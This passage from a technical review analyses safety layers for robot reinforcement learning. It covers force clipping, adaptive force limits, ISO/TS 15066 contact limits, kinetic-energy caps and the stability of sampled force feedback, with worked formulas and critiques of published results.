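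SERL shows that an agent can learn through a clipped controller. After 20 minutes of training, its policy for inserting a component into a circuit board succeeded in all 100 trials. In HIL-SERL, trained policies assembled parts of a computer's motherboard, and the computer then started up. Luo and colleagues call clipping crucial for such tasks, but they report no SERL run without it, so the experiments do not show how much damage it prevented.

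Clipping also doesn't work for policies that command forces directly, because their commands contain no target pose to clip. The designer has to limit the commanded force instead. For example, Luo and colleagues had the HIL-SERL policy command forces and torques at the hand for two fast tasks, knocking a block out of a tower with a whip and flipping an object in a pan.

### A limit that shrinks on contact

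A fixed clip applies the same ceiling in open air as in contact, although only contact needs a low one. *SHaRe-RL* uses a force sensor to tell the two situations apart. Its safety layer limits the commanded force in each direction to

F_lim = α(F)·F_max

where F is the size of the measured contact force, F_max is a fixed maximum, and α is a number that falls from 1 towards a minimum, α_min, as F rises:

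α(F) = α_min + (1 − α_min)·e^(−F/θ)

The constant θ, in newtons, sets how quickly the limit falls. On the robot in the paper, a UR3e arm fitting industrial connectors, the limit was 30 newtons in open air and settled at 5 newtons in contact.

To find where the limit settles, *SHaRe-RL* assumes rigid contact: the force measured on one pass equals the force commanded on the previous pass. If the policy keeps asking for more than the limit allows, the commanded force equals the limit, so

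F_next = α(F)·F_max

The force stops changing at a fixed point F*, where F* = α(F*)·F_max. For F_max = 30 and F* = 5, α(F*) has to be 1/6. Substituting the formula for α and solving for θ gives

θ = F* / ln[(1 − α_min)/(F*/F_max − α_min)]

A designer can therefore choose the contact force and calculate θ from it. But the force also has to return to the fixed point after a disturbance. If it is off by a small amount d, it will be off by about α′(F*)·F_max·d on the next pass, where α′ is the slope of α. The slope is negative, so the force alternates between too high and too low. The error shrinks only if

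|α′(F*)|·F_max < 1

For this α, the left side works out to (F* − α_min·F_max)/θ. The result is sensitive to α_min:

| α_min | θ | Size of slope | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.92 N | 1.04 | Ends up alternating between about 3.9 and 6.6 N |
| 0.12 | 1.70 N | 0.82 | Settles at 5 N |

With α_min at 0.12 and a first contact force of 30 newtons, the next values are 3.6, 6.8, 4.1, 6.0 and 4.4 newtons, converging toward 5. The usable range of α_min is narrow, since the force never settles when α_min is below about 0.104. When α_min is 0.167 or above, the limit cannot fall to 5 newtons because α_min·F_max is already at least that high.

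### What the tests and the proof cover

In a collision test, the robot received a command of 20 newtons against a rigid stop. Over 20 trials, the measured force settled within 1 newton of the 5-newton target in 0.303 seconds on average. After settling, the force had a mean error of 0.004 newtons and a standard deviation of 0.37 newtons.

*SHaRe-RL* also compares the adaptive limit with HIL-SERL-style clipping in demonstrations recorded by a person steering the robot. With the adaptive limit, 100% of the demonstrations succeeded, in an average of 4.5 seconds, compared with 90% and 5.2 seconds with clipping. The failures were timeouts, so this is evidence that the adaptive limit makes the robot faster, not that it makes the robot gentler. The comparison also doesn't show how a learning agent would perform under each limit.

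The collision test suggests that the rigid-contact assumption is far from accurate. In the idealised calculation with α_min at 0.12, the force is within 1 newton of its target after about four passes. The controller that applies the limit runs at 500 hertz, so four passes take 8 milliseconds, but the real robot took nearly 40 times as long. *SHaRe-RL* mentions measurement noise and smoothing in the controller, and the gripper and connector also flex.

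Delay and smoothing only slow the approach to the fixed point, because they don't make the measured force swing more widely than the commanded force. But if the hand bounces on a stiff surface, the measured force can swing more widely, and then a slope below 1 no longer guarantees that the force settles.

*SHaRe-RL* says that its mechanism "provably bounds interaction forces during exploration". The proof shows that, under rigid contact, the force converges to 5 newtons from nearby values, but not that it stays below 5 newtons on the way there. At the first touch, the sensor has not yet measured any force, so the limit is still 30 newtons. The only fixed bound is therefore on the command, at 30 newtons, and the arm's momentum can push the contact force above that. If the sensor fails and reads zero, the limit stays at 30 newtons throughout the contact. A reversed sign in the sensor reading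 would make the velocity law unstable, but it is harmless here because the formula uses only the size of the force.

### Overshoot before a force limit acts

A limit triggered by a force reading can act only after some force has built up. Pagliara, Ferrentino and colleagues (2024), in *Safe haptic teleoperations of admittance controlled robots*, measured this effect on a robot arm that wrote on a blackboard with chalk while a person guided it remotely. When the contact force exceeded 12 newtons, their program stopped following the person's hand and held the target at a fixed depth behind the surface. It calculated that depth from the stiffness of the controller and the blackboard, so that the steady force would be 12 newtons.

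A person writing by hand pressed with a peak force of 12 newtons. The robot's peak was about 137 newtons higher without the limit and about 14 newtons higher with it, or roughly 26 newtons in total. This is a large improvement, but it comes from one successful run with each setup, and the robot still pressed with more than twice the threshold force. Pagliara and colleagues state that the force always exceeds the threshold before the limit can act, and that they cannot guarantee a strict bound. They attribute this mainly to approximate knowledge of the surface. The excess was clearest as the chalk made or broke contact.

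Reference clipping has no such delay because it is active before contact. The spring can never pull with more than k_p·Δ, so the only overshoot comes from the arm's motion.

### Targets that run ahead

A target that has moved far into a surface also makes it hard for the robot to pull away. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *A Passivity-based Nonlinear Admittance Control with Application to Powered Upper-limb Control*, call this *wall sticking*. Their robot was a wearable arm for lifting heavy loads, with a force sensor at the handle but none where the arm touched its surroundings. In an ordinary admittance controller, the person's push moves a simulated mass, and the arm follows that mass. If the arm hits a wall that no sensor detects, the simulated mass keeps moving into the wall. When the person pulls back, the arm stays against the wall until the simulated mass has returned to the surface.

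The same thing can happen to a policy that commands positions in small steps, if the program adds each step to the previous target. Suppose the policy commands 1 centimetre of downward motion 10 times a second while the hand presses on a table. After 2 seconds, the target is 20 centimetres below the surface. If the policy then reverses direction at the same rate, the hand will keep pressing for another 2 seconds.

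Clipping solves this only if the program stores the clipped target. If it clips the error and stores the original target, the force stays at 5 newtons, but the hand still can't leave the table until the stored target comes back up. In SERL, each action is a displacement from the hand's current pose, so old steps don't accumulate. *Potential-Field Action Representation for Reinforcement Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) builds up its target step by step, but keeps it within a set distance of the robot's measured position.

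Kim and colleagues solved the problem by connecting the arm to the simulated mass with a simulated spring and damper. When the wall stops the arm, the spring stretches and stops the simulated mass a short distance ahead. Their controller is *passive*, meaning it never puts out more energy than it has received or stored, so it needs no sensor at the wall and no model of the load.

### Clipping compared with other controllers

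Johannsmeier and Narang compared five controllers on a Franka arm, each receiving a new target 10 times a second. In the tracking test, the hand followed a square path while moving up and down. In the contact test, the hand moved down onto a hard surface until the program detected a force above 10 newtons. The program checked the force only 10 times a second, to imitate a policy's slow reaction. The table gives the average tracking error in the three directions of motion and the peak contact force.

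| Controller | Tracking error (x, y, z) | Peak force |
|---|---|---|
| Johannsmeier and Narang's own: smoothed target, inertia compensation, calculated damping | 16.8, 14.1, 9.6 mm | 22.5 N |
| Calculated damping only | 16.6, 14.1, 9.6 mm | 33.9 N |
| Plain spring and damper | 24.8, 22.5, 16.2 mm | 46.5 N |
| Plain, with an added term that builds up while an error lasts | 24.8, 22.4, 16.0 mm | 45.0 N |
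| Plain, with reference clipping (HIL-SERL) | 100.5, 37.2, 16.8 mm | 28.2 N |

The formulas for the plain and clipped controllers differ only in the clip, so comparing these two shows the effect of clipping most clearly. Clipping cut the peak force by about 40%, from 46.5 to 28.2 newtons, but it quadrupled the tracking error in one direction because the hand fell far behind its target. This lag matters less when the hand is approaching a socket than when it has to follow a precise path.

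Johannsmeier and Narang's controller had a lower peak force without that lag. It limits the target's speed and acceleration instead of using a clip. In five training runs on inserting a memory card, replacing the HIL-SERL controller with this one raised the average success rate from 88% to 99% and cut the average insertion time from 5.2 to 4.07 seconds. The two controllers differ in several ways, so the gain cannot be attributed to removing the clip alone. Johannsmeier and Narang do not guarantee a maximum force, and every controller in the contact test produced a force more than twice the 10-newton threshold.

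The clipped controller's peak contact force also exceeded the limit on its spring force. With the listed stiffness and a vertical clip of at most 5.5 millimetres, the spring could supply no more than 16.5 newtons, but the contact force reached 28.2 newtons. The arm's momentum probably supplied most of the difference, because the damper was resisting the hand's motion into the surface.

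## Limits on speed, acceleration and impact energy

A moving arm carries energy into a contact, and limiting motor force does not remove that energy. Engineers therefore also limit the arm's speed, acceleration or kinetic energy before contact. The kinetic energy is ½·m·v², where m is the effective mass, which is the robot's apparent mass at the point of impact in the direction of the blow.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
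|---|---|---|
| Speed cap | How fast the hand or a joint moves | The mass behind a blow, and the force once the hand is at rest |
| Acceleration cap | How quickly the speed changes | The final speed, if the arm has time to build it up |
| Kinetic-energy cap | Speed and effective mass together | The peak force, which also depends on the stiffness of the object |
| Force limit | The force that the controller commands, or its response to measured force | The momentum that the arm already has at first touch |

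Commercial arms combine several limits. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) lists the safety presets of the UR10e, a collaborative arm that weighs 33.5 kilograms. The second strictest preset limits tool speed to 0.75 metres per second, tool force to 120 newtons and the arm's momentum to 10 kilogram-metres per second. It also requires the arm to stop within 0.3 seconds and 0.3 metres. The loosest preset allows a tool speed of 5 metres per second and a tool force of 250 newtons.

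A robot's hand can move at different speeds under the same cap on joint speed. When one joint turns at the 2018 cap of 0.1 radians per second, a hand 80 centimetres from its axis moves at 8 centimetres per second, and several joints turning together can move it faster. To limit impacts, a designer has to cap the speed of the hand, and of the elbow if it can hit something.

### Slow to speed up, free to stop

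The layer in the 2017 clip experiment contains an acceleration limit that works in one direction only. After adding the force term, Vecerik and colleagues restricted the velocity signal to limit "the maximal speed increase while still allowing the agent to stop quickly", which they say made the control more stable. They give no formula or value. The simplest rule that fits the description is

|u_new| ≤ |u_old| + a_max·Δt

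where u_old and u_new are the velocities that the layer sends to the arm on successive passes, Δt is the time between passes (1 millisecond in the experiment) and a_max is the largest permitted rise in speed per second.

With a_max at 0.5 metres per second squared, the speed can rise by at most 0.1 metres per second in the 200 milliseconds between two agent commands. A wild exploratory action therefore takes effect gradually, and the force term has time to respond if the hand touches something. The limit does not apply to braking, so a command to stop passes through at once. If it did, a hand moving at 0.25 metres per second would need half a second and 6 centimetres to stop. The real arm still needs some time to stop because its motors have limited braking power. At a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it stops from the same speed in 50 milliseconds and about 6 millimetres.

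The acceleration limit can delay release from a contact. In the earlier example, the hand presses on a surface with 20 newtons and sits 0.4 millimetres past the point of first touch. If the agent then commands 5 centimetres per second away from the surface, the contact force falls to zero in about 5.5 milliseconds under the force law alone. But the hand starts from rest, so any movement raises its speed, and the acceleration limit stretches the release to 40 milliseconds. If a fingertip is caught between the clip and its housing, the limit slows the retreat that would free it.

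A rule about speed alone also allows commands that no motor can follow. For example, the command can jump from 5 centimetres per second forwards to 5 centimetres per second backwards in a single pass, because the speed has not risen.

A better rule accounts for direction. When the external force and the commanded velocity point the same way, the hand is yielding to the force, so the layer can apply a looser acceleration limit. It still needs that limit and a speed cap, because a person or a wall may be behind the robot. The 2017 appendix does not describe how the layer handled this case. The agent described there also commanded seven joints separately, so limiting one joint but not the others would take the hand off its intended path.

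### Force at the moment of impact

Suppose an effective mass m strikes a fixed spring of stiffness K at speed v, and the motors neither push nor brake. The spring reaches its greatest compression x when it has absorbed all the kinetic energy:

½·m·v² = ½·K·x²

This gives x = v·√(m/K). The peak force is K·x, or

F_peak = v·√(m·K)

and the mass takes a quarter of a full oscillation to get there:

t_peak = (π/2)·√(m/K)

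International guidance on robot safety models a human hand as a spring with a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. If a robot with an effective mass of 3 kilograms strikes a hand at 0.25 metres per second and the hand cannot move away, the force peaks at about 119 newtons after 10 milliseconds, with the tissue compressed by 1.6 millimetres. Halving the speed reduces the peak force by 50%, compared with 29% for halving the mass.

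In the running example, the speed cap keeps the peak impact force close to the 20-newton ceiling on steady force. With the same effective mass, the formula gives a peak of about 19 newtons when the hand meets the example surface (50,000 newtons per metre) at the capped speed of 5 centimetres per second. At 25 centimetres per second, the peak would be 97 newtons, even if the designer raised k_f to keep the steady force at 20.

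Force feedback does little to reduce the peak force, even though a 1,000-hertz loop runs ten times in 10 milliseconds, because the motors have to remove the energy within a millimetre or two. Suppose they can brake with 30 newtons at the hand. Braking from the instant of contact would lower the peak from 119 newtons to 92. If the program instead waits for a reading of 10 newtons, then needs 4 milliseconds to filter the reading and build up motor torque, the peak is about 110 newtons. Halving the approach speed would lower the peak to 59 newtons without any force feedback.

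### How much fast detection helps

Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions between three robots and a device that imitates the back of a hand. Some of the robots had soft, air-filled pads that could also trigger a stop when the pressure inside them rose. This let the team separate the effect of padding from that of detection.

When the device could slide away, the pad alone lowered the peak force by about 40% on the UR10e and 46% on the KUKA iiwa, a lighter collaborative arm. Connecting the pad to the robot's stop function did not lower it further, because the impact was over before the stop could affect the peak.

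When the device was fixed in place, stopping mattered much more. On the UR10e with its loosest preset, the pad alone lowered the peak by 6% on average, the pad with an ordinary protective stop by 10%, and the pad with an emergency stop by 56%. The robot reacted about equally soon with either stop, so Svarny and colleagues attribute the difference to the way it stopped. The pad also gave the robot more time to react, because it detected contact at a few newtons and pads of this type can compress by up to 16 millimetres, which takes roughly 50 milliseconds at 0.3 metres per second.

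An arm without padding cannot start braking before its hard surface makes contact. The KUKA iiwa has torque sensors in every joint, but even when these triggered its most abrupt stop, some peaks came close to 400 newtons at speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second. The spring formula gives 433 newtons for 10 kilograms at that top speed with no braking. When neither the torque limit nor the pad triggered a stop, the force exceeded the measuring device's 500-newton range even at low speeds, presumably because the motors kept pushing. Detection is therefore useful, mainly because it prevents further force after the first peak.

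The formula can also underestimate the peak force if the effective mass is wrong. Svarny and colleagues calculated the UR10e's effective mass from the momentum it delivered and got 60 kilograms in some slow collisions, where a model of the arm predicted 12.5. An error of that size would make the predicted peak about 2.2 times too low. They suggest that the controller's behaviour during the collision matters as well as the arm's mass, and they recommend measuring forces on the actual installation.

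### Force limits for the human body

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published contact limits for industrial robots in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The current standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2, contains such limits in an annex that ISO (2025) labels informative, meaning that it gives guidance, not requirements. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the 2025 edition adopted the 2016 limits unchanged.

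ISO distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot can clamp a body part against something else, from transient contact, in which the body part is free to recoil. The quasi-static limits rest largely on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the subjects felt pain. For transient contact, which lasts less than half a second, the specification doubles the limits everywhere except on the skull, forehead and face. Both sets of limits are based on the onset of pain, which comes before injury. The values are "expected to evolve", according to the specification.

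A body part that can recoil takes up less energy. Zanella and colleagues derive the effect from conservation of momentum. At the moment of greatest compression, the robot and the body part move at the same speed, so they keep some of the kinetic energy as motion. The rest, which compresses the tissue, is ½·μ·v², where

μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H)

m_R is the robot's effective mass and m_H is that of the body part. The highest permissible speed is then

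v_max = F_max/√(μ·K)

A clamped body part behaves as if it were infinitely heavy, so μ equals m_R. ISO/TS 15066 derives its formula by assuming that the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any rebound.

The table gives the body values as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The last two columns apply the formula to a robot with an effective mass of 3 kilograms, using the transient limit for a free body part and the quasi-static limit for a clamped one.

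| Body region | Quasi-static limit (N) | Stiffness (N/m) | Effective mass (kg) | Top speed, free (m/s) | Top speed, clamped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 150,000 | 4.4 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Face | 65 | 75,000 | 4.4 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Neck | 150 | 50,000 | 1.2 | 1.45 | 0.39 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 35,000 | 40 | 1.34 | 0.65 |
| Chest | 140 | 25,000 | 40 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
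| Abdomen | 110 | 10,000 | 40 | 1.32 | 0.64 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 25,000 | 40 | 1.36 | 0.66 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 30,000 | 3 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 40,000 | 2 | 1.46 | 0.46 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75,000 | 0.6 | 1.45 | 0.30 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 50,000 | 75 | 1.16 | 0.57 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 60,000 | 75 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

Clamping matters most for the hand, which is light and normally moves out of the way. Zanella and colleagues criticise ISO/TS 15066 because its formula uses the body part's ordinary mass even when the part is trapped. For a trapped hand and a 3-kilogram robot, the formula gives a speed limit of 0.72 metres per second, but treating the hand as immovable lowers the limit to 0.30.

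A robot can seldom detect which body part it might hit, so the speed limit in a simple installation has to be safe for a face, possibly a trapped one. Zanella and colleagues calculate that limit as 0.10 metres per second for a Franka arm with no gripper. The robot could move more than ten times faster if it could reliably detect that only a free arm or torso was within reach.

The robot's own effective mass is uncertain too. ISO/TS 15066 suggests estimating it as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts. This usually overstates the mass, so it slows the robot more than necessary. For a blow to the chest, Zanella and colleagues found that the estimate limited the Franka to 57% of the average speed permitted when they calculated the mass for each pose and direction. In some poses, though, the true mass is higher than the estimate and the permitted speed is unsafe. *A General Safety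 Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) adds that the approximation leads to excessive contact forces with heavy robots.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose using an impedance controller to lower the arm's effective mass, so that it behaves like a lighter arm, and report higher permitted speeds in simulation. Such a controller can act only as fast as its sensors and motors respond, so the force of a stiff contact may peak before the effective mass drops.

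Contact area also matters, because ISO/TS 15066 limits pressure as well as force. Where pressure is the tighter limit, the permissible force is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, so halving the area halves the permissible speed. A clip with narrow prongs may need a much lower speed limit than the rounded arm that carries it.

The speed limit of 250 millimetres per second appears often in this field. It is the "reduced speed" of ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robot itself. According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), the new edition also uses it to define a class of low-risk robots, Class I. A Class I robot has at most 10 kilograms of moving mass and physically cannot exceed 250 millimetres per second or 50 newtons, so a stronger arm with a software cap does not qualify.

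Even these robots may harm some parts of the body. Ferraro and colleagues interpret the 50-newton figure as a clamping force, which would not cover the initial impact. By the spring model, a robot at full speed, with half of 10 kilograms as its effective mass, would hit an unclamped face with about 105 newtons, above the limit of 65.

### ContactRL and its energy cap

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined a learned policy with a kinetic-energy cap. They taught a UR3e, a small collaborative arm, to pick small objects from a person's open palm, where the gripper may well touch the hand. They counted any force on the palm above 50 newtons as a violation.

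The agent learned to be gentle mostly through its reward. When it was rewarded only for reaching the object, 52% of simulated attempts exceeded 50 newtons. Adding a reward term for low force reduced this to 13%. The final version doubled that term's weight and added terms for smooth motion and for smaller steps near the hand, and the share fell to 0.2%.

The reward still does not rule out a hard blow. On contact, the force term is 50 minus the force in newtons. The final version doubles this term, and reaching the object earns a bonus of 500. An agent that hits the palm with 100 newtons therefore loses 100 points but gains 500.

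Mulkana and colleagues also give two figures for the final violation rate. Their table lists one violation and a rate of 0.20%, but elsewhere they describe one violation in 1,000 episodes, which is 0.1%. The difference matters little, since one violation in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5%.

For the real robot, Mulkana and colleagues added a small program between the policy and the arm. It smooths the velocity command and then enforces

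½·m·v² ≤ 0.30 joules, with m = 0.93 kilograms

This gives a speed cap of √(2 × 0.30/0.93), or 0.80 metres per second. If a command exceeds the cap, the program scales it down and keeps its direction. In 360 handovers with twelve people, the measured force on the palm always stayed below 10 newtons, and in most handovers it stayed below 3.

Mulkana and colleagues state that the energy cap keeps the contact force below 50 newtons, but the spring model gives higher forces. If a fixed hand absorbs energy E at contact stiffness K, the peak force is √(2·E·K), which is about 212 newtons for 0.30 joules and 75,000 newtons per metre. A free hand of 0.6 kilograms would still experience a peak of about 133 newtons. To guarantee 50 newtons against a fixed hand, the cap would have to be about 0.017 joules, which corresponds to a speed of 0.19 metres per second. The effective mass of 0.93 kilograms also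 looks low for an arm and gripper together. If it were 3 kilograms, a blow at the capped speed would peak at about 380 newtons.

The low forces must therefore have another cause. By the same model, a peak of 10 newtons on a fixed hand corresponds to a contact speed of about 4 centimetres per second, a twentieth of the cap. The agent had learned to take small steps near the hand, so it probably touched the palm slowly. A palm held in the air is also probably softer than the model's fixed hand, and Mulkana and colleagues told the participants to be cautious.

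The measurement may be part of the explanation. The force sensor sits at the wrist, behind the gripper, so it does not directly measure the force that stops the gripper. Unless the program corrects for the gripper's inertia, the sensor understates the force of a short blow. The sampling rate matters less, because at 250 readings per second the sensor would miss at most about 16% of the blow's peak force.

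The 360 handovers are good evidence that the whole system was gentle in this task. They are weak evidence about the speed cap's own effect, because every handover on the real robot used the cap and the policy probably stayed well below it at contact. The cap limits how fast the arm can move if the policy behaves unexpectedly, but that limit is too high for a fragile part or a trapped hand.

### Limiting only the energy of approach

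A cap on an arm's total kinetic energy restricts more than the approach to a person. It also counts sideways motion, movement of the elbow and, as with the simple acceleration rule, retreat. Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026), in *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, proposed counting only the energy directed at an expected contact:

K_approach = ½·m_d·v_d² if v_d > 0, and 0 otherwise

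Here v_d is the hand's speed towards the contact and m_d is the arm's effective mass in that direction. When the hand moves away, K_approach is zero, so the cap does not restrict retreat.

Zanella and colleagues enforce the cap with a safety filter, a program that checks each command and changes it only if needed. The filter makes the smallest change to the joint torques that satisfies

dK_approach/dt ≤ γ·(K_max − K_approach)

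where K_max is the energy cap and γ is a positive constant. The closer the energy comes to the cap, the more slowly the filter lets it rise, and at the cap it cannot rise at all. Because the filter needs only the torque commands and a model of the arm, it could work beneath a learned policy, although the experiments used an ordinary impedance controller.

In their main experiment, Zanella and colleagues had a Franka arm reach forwards towards a target under an energy cap of 0.05 joules. They compared their filter with one that capped the total energy at the same value.

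| | No cap | Total energy capped | Approach energy capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak hand speed | 0.61 m/s | 0.14 m/s | 0.56 m/s |
| Peak approach energy | 0.24 J | below 0.01 J | about 0.05 J |
| Peak total energy | 1.88 J | about 0.05 J | 1.56 J |

The new filter allowed four times the hand speed because the total cap had left more than 80% of the permitted approach energy unused. The extra speed also raises the impact force. For a fixed human hand with a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the spring model predicts a peak of about 87 newtons at 0.05 joules, compared with less than 39 newtons at 0.01 joules. Both are below the 140-newton limit for a trapped hand, but 87 newtons is above the 65-newton limit for the face.

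The method depends on knowing the direction of contact. When Zanella and colleagues protected the sideways direction during the same forward reach, the hand moved at 0.57 metres per second, almost as fast as with no cap. They present this as a benefit because the filter leaves harmless motion alone. But a robot that misjudged a person's position by 90 degrees would strike that person with almost no reduction in speed. A total cap makes the robot slower but protects in every direction, and Zanella and colleagues recommend it when the contact direction is unknown.

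They also had the arm trace a circle 34 centimetres across, once every two seconds. The filter held the approach energy near 0.05 joules, down from the 0.16 it would otherwise have reached, and barely changed the return stroke. But slowing the approach also changed the hand's path in the other direction, which could matter for a precise task.

In the last experiment, the arm ran into a soft object once without the filter and once with the filter capping its kinetic energy at 0.25 joules. The estimated peak force was 13.4 newtons without the filter and 10.3 newtons with it, a 23% reduction. In both trials the arm then kept pressing with about 9 newtons. An energy cap does not limit this sustained force, because a hand at rest has no kinetic energy, so the layer still needs a force ceiling from the velocity law or from reference clipping.

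## Why the agent and the safety layer run at different rates

In the 2017 clip experiment, the agent acted at 5 hertz and the safety layer at 1,000. According to Vecerik and colleagues, this split let them keep a slow agent and still have a physically safe system. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Contact force builds up within milliseconds.
2. An agent that acts at 5 hertz holds each command for 200 milliseconds, which is too long to respond to contact by itself.
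3. Force feedback is stable only if it updates often enough for the stiffness of the contact.
4. An agent that makes fewer decisions learns more easily.

Contact therefore calls for a fast program and learning for a slow one, so designers use two programs.

In the running example, the contact force has a time constant of 8 milliseconds, and without the safety layer it would reach 500 newtons within one agent command. An agent could keep the added force to 20 newtons per command by moving at no more than 2 millimetres per second wherever contact was possible, but this would be too slow for the 2018 experiments. Each attempt began about 5 centimetres from the socket, so the approach would take 25 seconds, and Vecerik and colleagues allowed 8 seconds for the whole attempt.

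### When force feedback becomes unstable

The slow program could also apply the force law itself, without a separate layer. To see why this fails, suppose that a controller reads the contact force F_n, calculates a velocity from it, and holds that velocity for a period T until the next reading. The hand moves T·(k_a·u − k_f·F_n) in that time, so on a surface of stiffness K the next force is

F_(n+1) = F_n + K·T·(k_a·u − k_f·F_n)

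The force stops changing at F* = k_a·u/k_f, the same steady force as before. Subtracting F* from both sides gives

F_(n+1) − F* = (1 − g)·(F_n − F*), where g = k_f·K·T

Each update therefore multiplies the error by 1 − g. If g is between 0 and 1, the force approaches its final value smoothly. If g is between 1 and 2, the force swings above and below that value, but each swing is smaller than the last. If g is above 2, the swings grow. The table uses the running example's constants, with k_f·K equal to 125 per second and a steady force of 20 newtons.

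| Update rate | g | Force at successive readings after first touch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Hz | 0.125 | 2.5, 4.7, 6.6, 8.3 N | Rises smoothly to 20 N |
| 100 Hz | 1.25 | 25, 18.8, 20.3, 19.9 N | Overshoots, then settles |
| 5 Hz | 25 | 500 N, then no contact | Unstable |

At 5 hertz, the first reading after contact is 500 newtons, and the law commands a retreat at 1.2 metres per second. The controller holds that velocity for 200 milliseconds, so the hand moves back 24 centimetres and then starts a new approach. If the designer also caps the final speed at 5 centimetres per second, the hand backs up only 10 millimetres, to the surface, and then drives into it again, reaching 500 newtons every 0.4 seconds. Real robots behave similarly. *Introduction to Dynamic Models for Robot Force Control* (Eppinger and Seering, 1987) reports that unstable force control often makes a robot repeatedly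 touch and leave the workpiece.

Engineers have known about the effect of slow sampling for decades. *Dynamics of digital force control* credits Whitney with analyzing it for a single axis. The paper describes a robot with a force loop around the usual position control. Commercial components made the sampling time longer than in an ordinary industrial robot, and the slow outer loop caused serious stability problems.

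The update rate also limits how gentle the layer can be. Since g has to stay below 2, k_f has to stay below 2/(K·T), and the steady force therefore has to be more than

k_a·u·K·T/2

For a command of 5 centimetres per second on the example surface, this force is 250 newtons at 5 hertz, 12.5 at 100 hertz and 1.25 at 1,000 hertz. No choice of constants lets a 5-hertz controller press on this surface with as little as 20 newtons at that commanded speed. If the designer keeps k_f at 0.0025 instead, the stiffest surface the hand can touch stably is 4,000 newtons per metre at 5 hertz, 80,000 at 100 hertz and 800,000 at 1,000 hertz.

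### Delay, inertia and flexibility

The calculation assumes that each force reading is current and that the arm carries out each velocity exactly. Real sensors and motors add delay. If every reading is one update old, g has to stay below 1 instead of 2, and the 100-hertz controller in the table becomes unstable. For a controller that updates very fast but responds after a delay τ, the condition is

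k_f·K·τ < π/2

In the running example, this allows a total delay of 12.6 milliseconds. A filter that averages the last ten readings at 1,000 hertz uses 4.5 milliseconds of that.

Stiffer contacts allow much less delay. *Towards High-Payload Admittance Control for Manual Guidance with Environmental Contact* (Haninger, Radke and colleagues, 2022) analyses force feedback on large industrial robots, using a model with a delay of 2.4 milliseconds and a surface stiffness of 500,000 newtons per metre. With the k_f of the running example, those figures give k_f·K·τ = 3, almost twice the limit. The simple condition on g misses this instability, because g is only 1.25 at 1,000 hertz.

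Contact tests by Haninger and colleagues also show how much inertia matters. Their controller updated 1,250 times a second and had a damping of 1,000 newton-seconds per metre, equivalent to a k_f of 0.001. On a table with a stiffness of 32,300 newtons per metre, g is about 0.03, so the simple law predicts a smooth rise to the desired 30 newtons, but the measured force peaked at 77.5 newtons. The robot was carrying a 16-kilogram payload, and the model used for the analysis follows position commands only up to about 3 hertz, so sending 1,250 commands a second does not make such a robot respond that fast.

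Adding a term that responded to how fast the force was changing, along with damping based on the robot's real velocity, lowered the peak force to 58.2 newtons. Reducing the table's stiffness to 2,700 newtons per metre lowered the peak further, to 34.4 newtons. A simple step-by-step approximation of the control law was less stable in contact than one that averaged neighbouring readings.

Flexibility in the arm can cause instability at any update rate. Eppinger and Seering modelled a typical industrial robot as two masses joined by a spring, similar to the model Hogan and Buerger describe. Against a rigid wall, the robot became unstable when the motor applied more than 1.16 newtons for each newton of force error. They analysed a controller that updates continuously, so faster sampling would not remove the limit. When they modelled the arm as a single rigid mass, force feedback was stable at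 every gain.

### Passivity of a sampled controller

Designers seldom know how stiff a contact will be, so many aim for a passive controller, which adds no energy of its own. But sampling can make even a simulated spring produce energy.

Suppose a controller simulates a spring of stiffness K and updates its force once every period T. While the hand compresses the spring, the controller uses a slightly old position, so the spring pushes back too weakly. While the spring expands, the old position makes it push too hard. The spring therefore returns more energy than the hand put in. On average the force is half a period late, so it is roughly

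K·x(t − T/2) ≈ K·x − (K·T/2)·v

The last term acts as negative damping of size K·T/2. Something else has to absorb at least that much energy, such as friction in the joints. Colgate derived the exact condition for simulated walls in the 1990s, and *Discrete-time control of bilateral teleoperation systems* (2020), a review of robots that people steer remotely, gives it as

b > K·T/2 + B

where b is the physical damping in the mechanism and B is the damping that the controller simulates. B is on the side that has to be small because simulated damping relies on a late estimate of velocity. When the hand vibrates at half the update rate, the lag is so large that the simulated damper pushes with the motion instead of against it.

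For a simulated spring of 1,000 newtons per metre with no simulated damping, the mechanism needs physical damping of at least 0.5 newton-seconds per metre at 1,000 hertz, 5 at 100 hertz and 100 at 5 hertz. The same half-period lag appears in Colgate's approximate method for testing more complicated controllers. *Robot Impedance Control and Passivity Analysis with Inner Torque and Velocity Feedback* (2014) applies the method to a robot's joints and varies the sampling time and the number of velocity readings a filter averages, since each adds lag.

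Passivity analysis can miss problems too. When Haninger and colleagues made their controller respond too strongly to changes in force, the 16-kilogram payload began to shake at 25 hertz in open air. Their passivity analysis had not predicted this, but an ordinary stability analysis did once it included the delay and the payload's own vibration.

### Minimum mass and maximum damping

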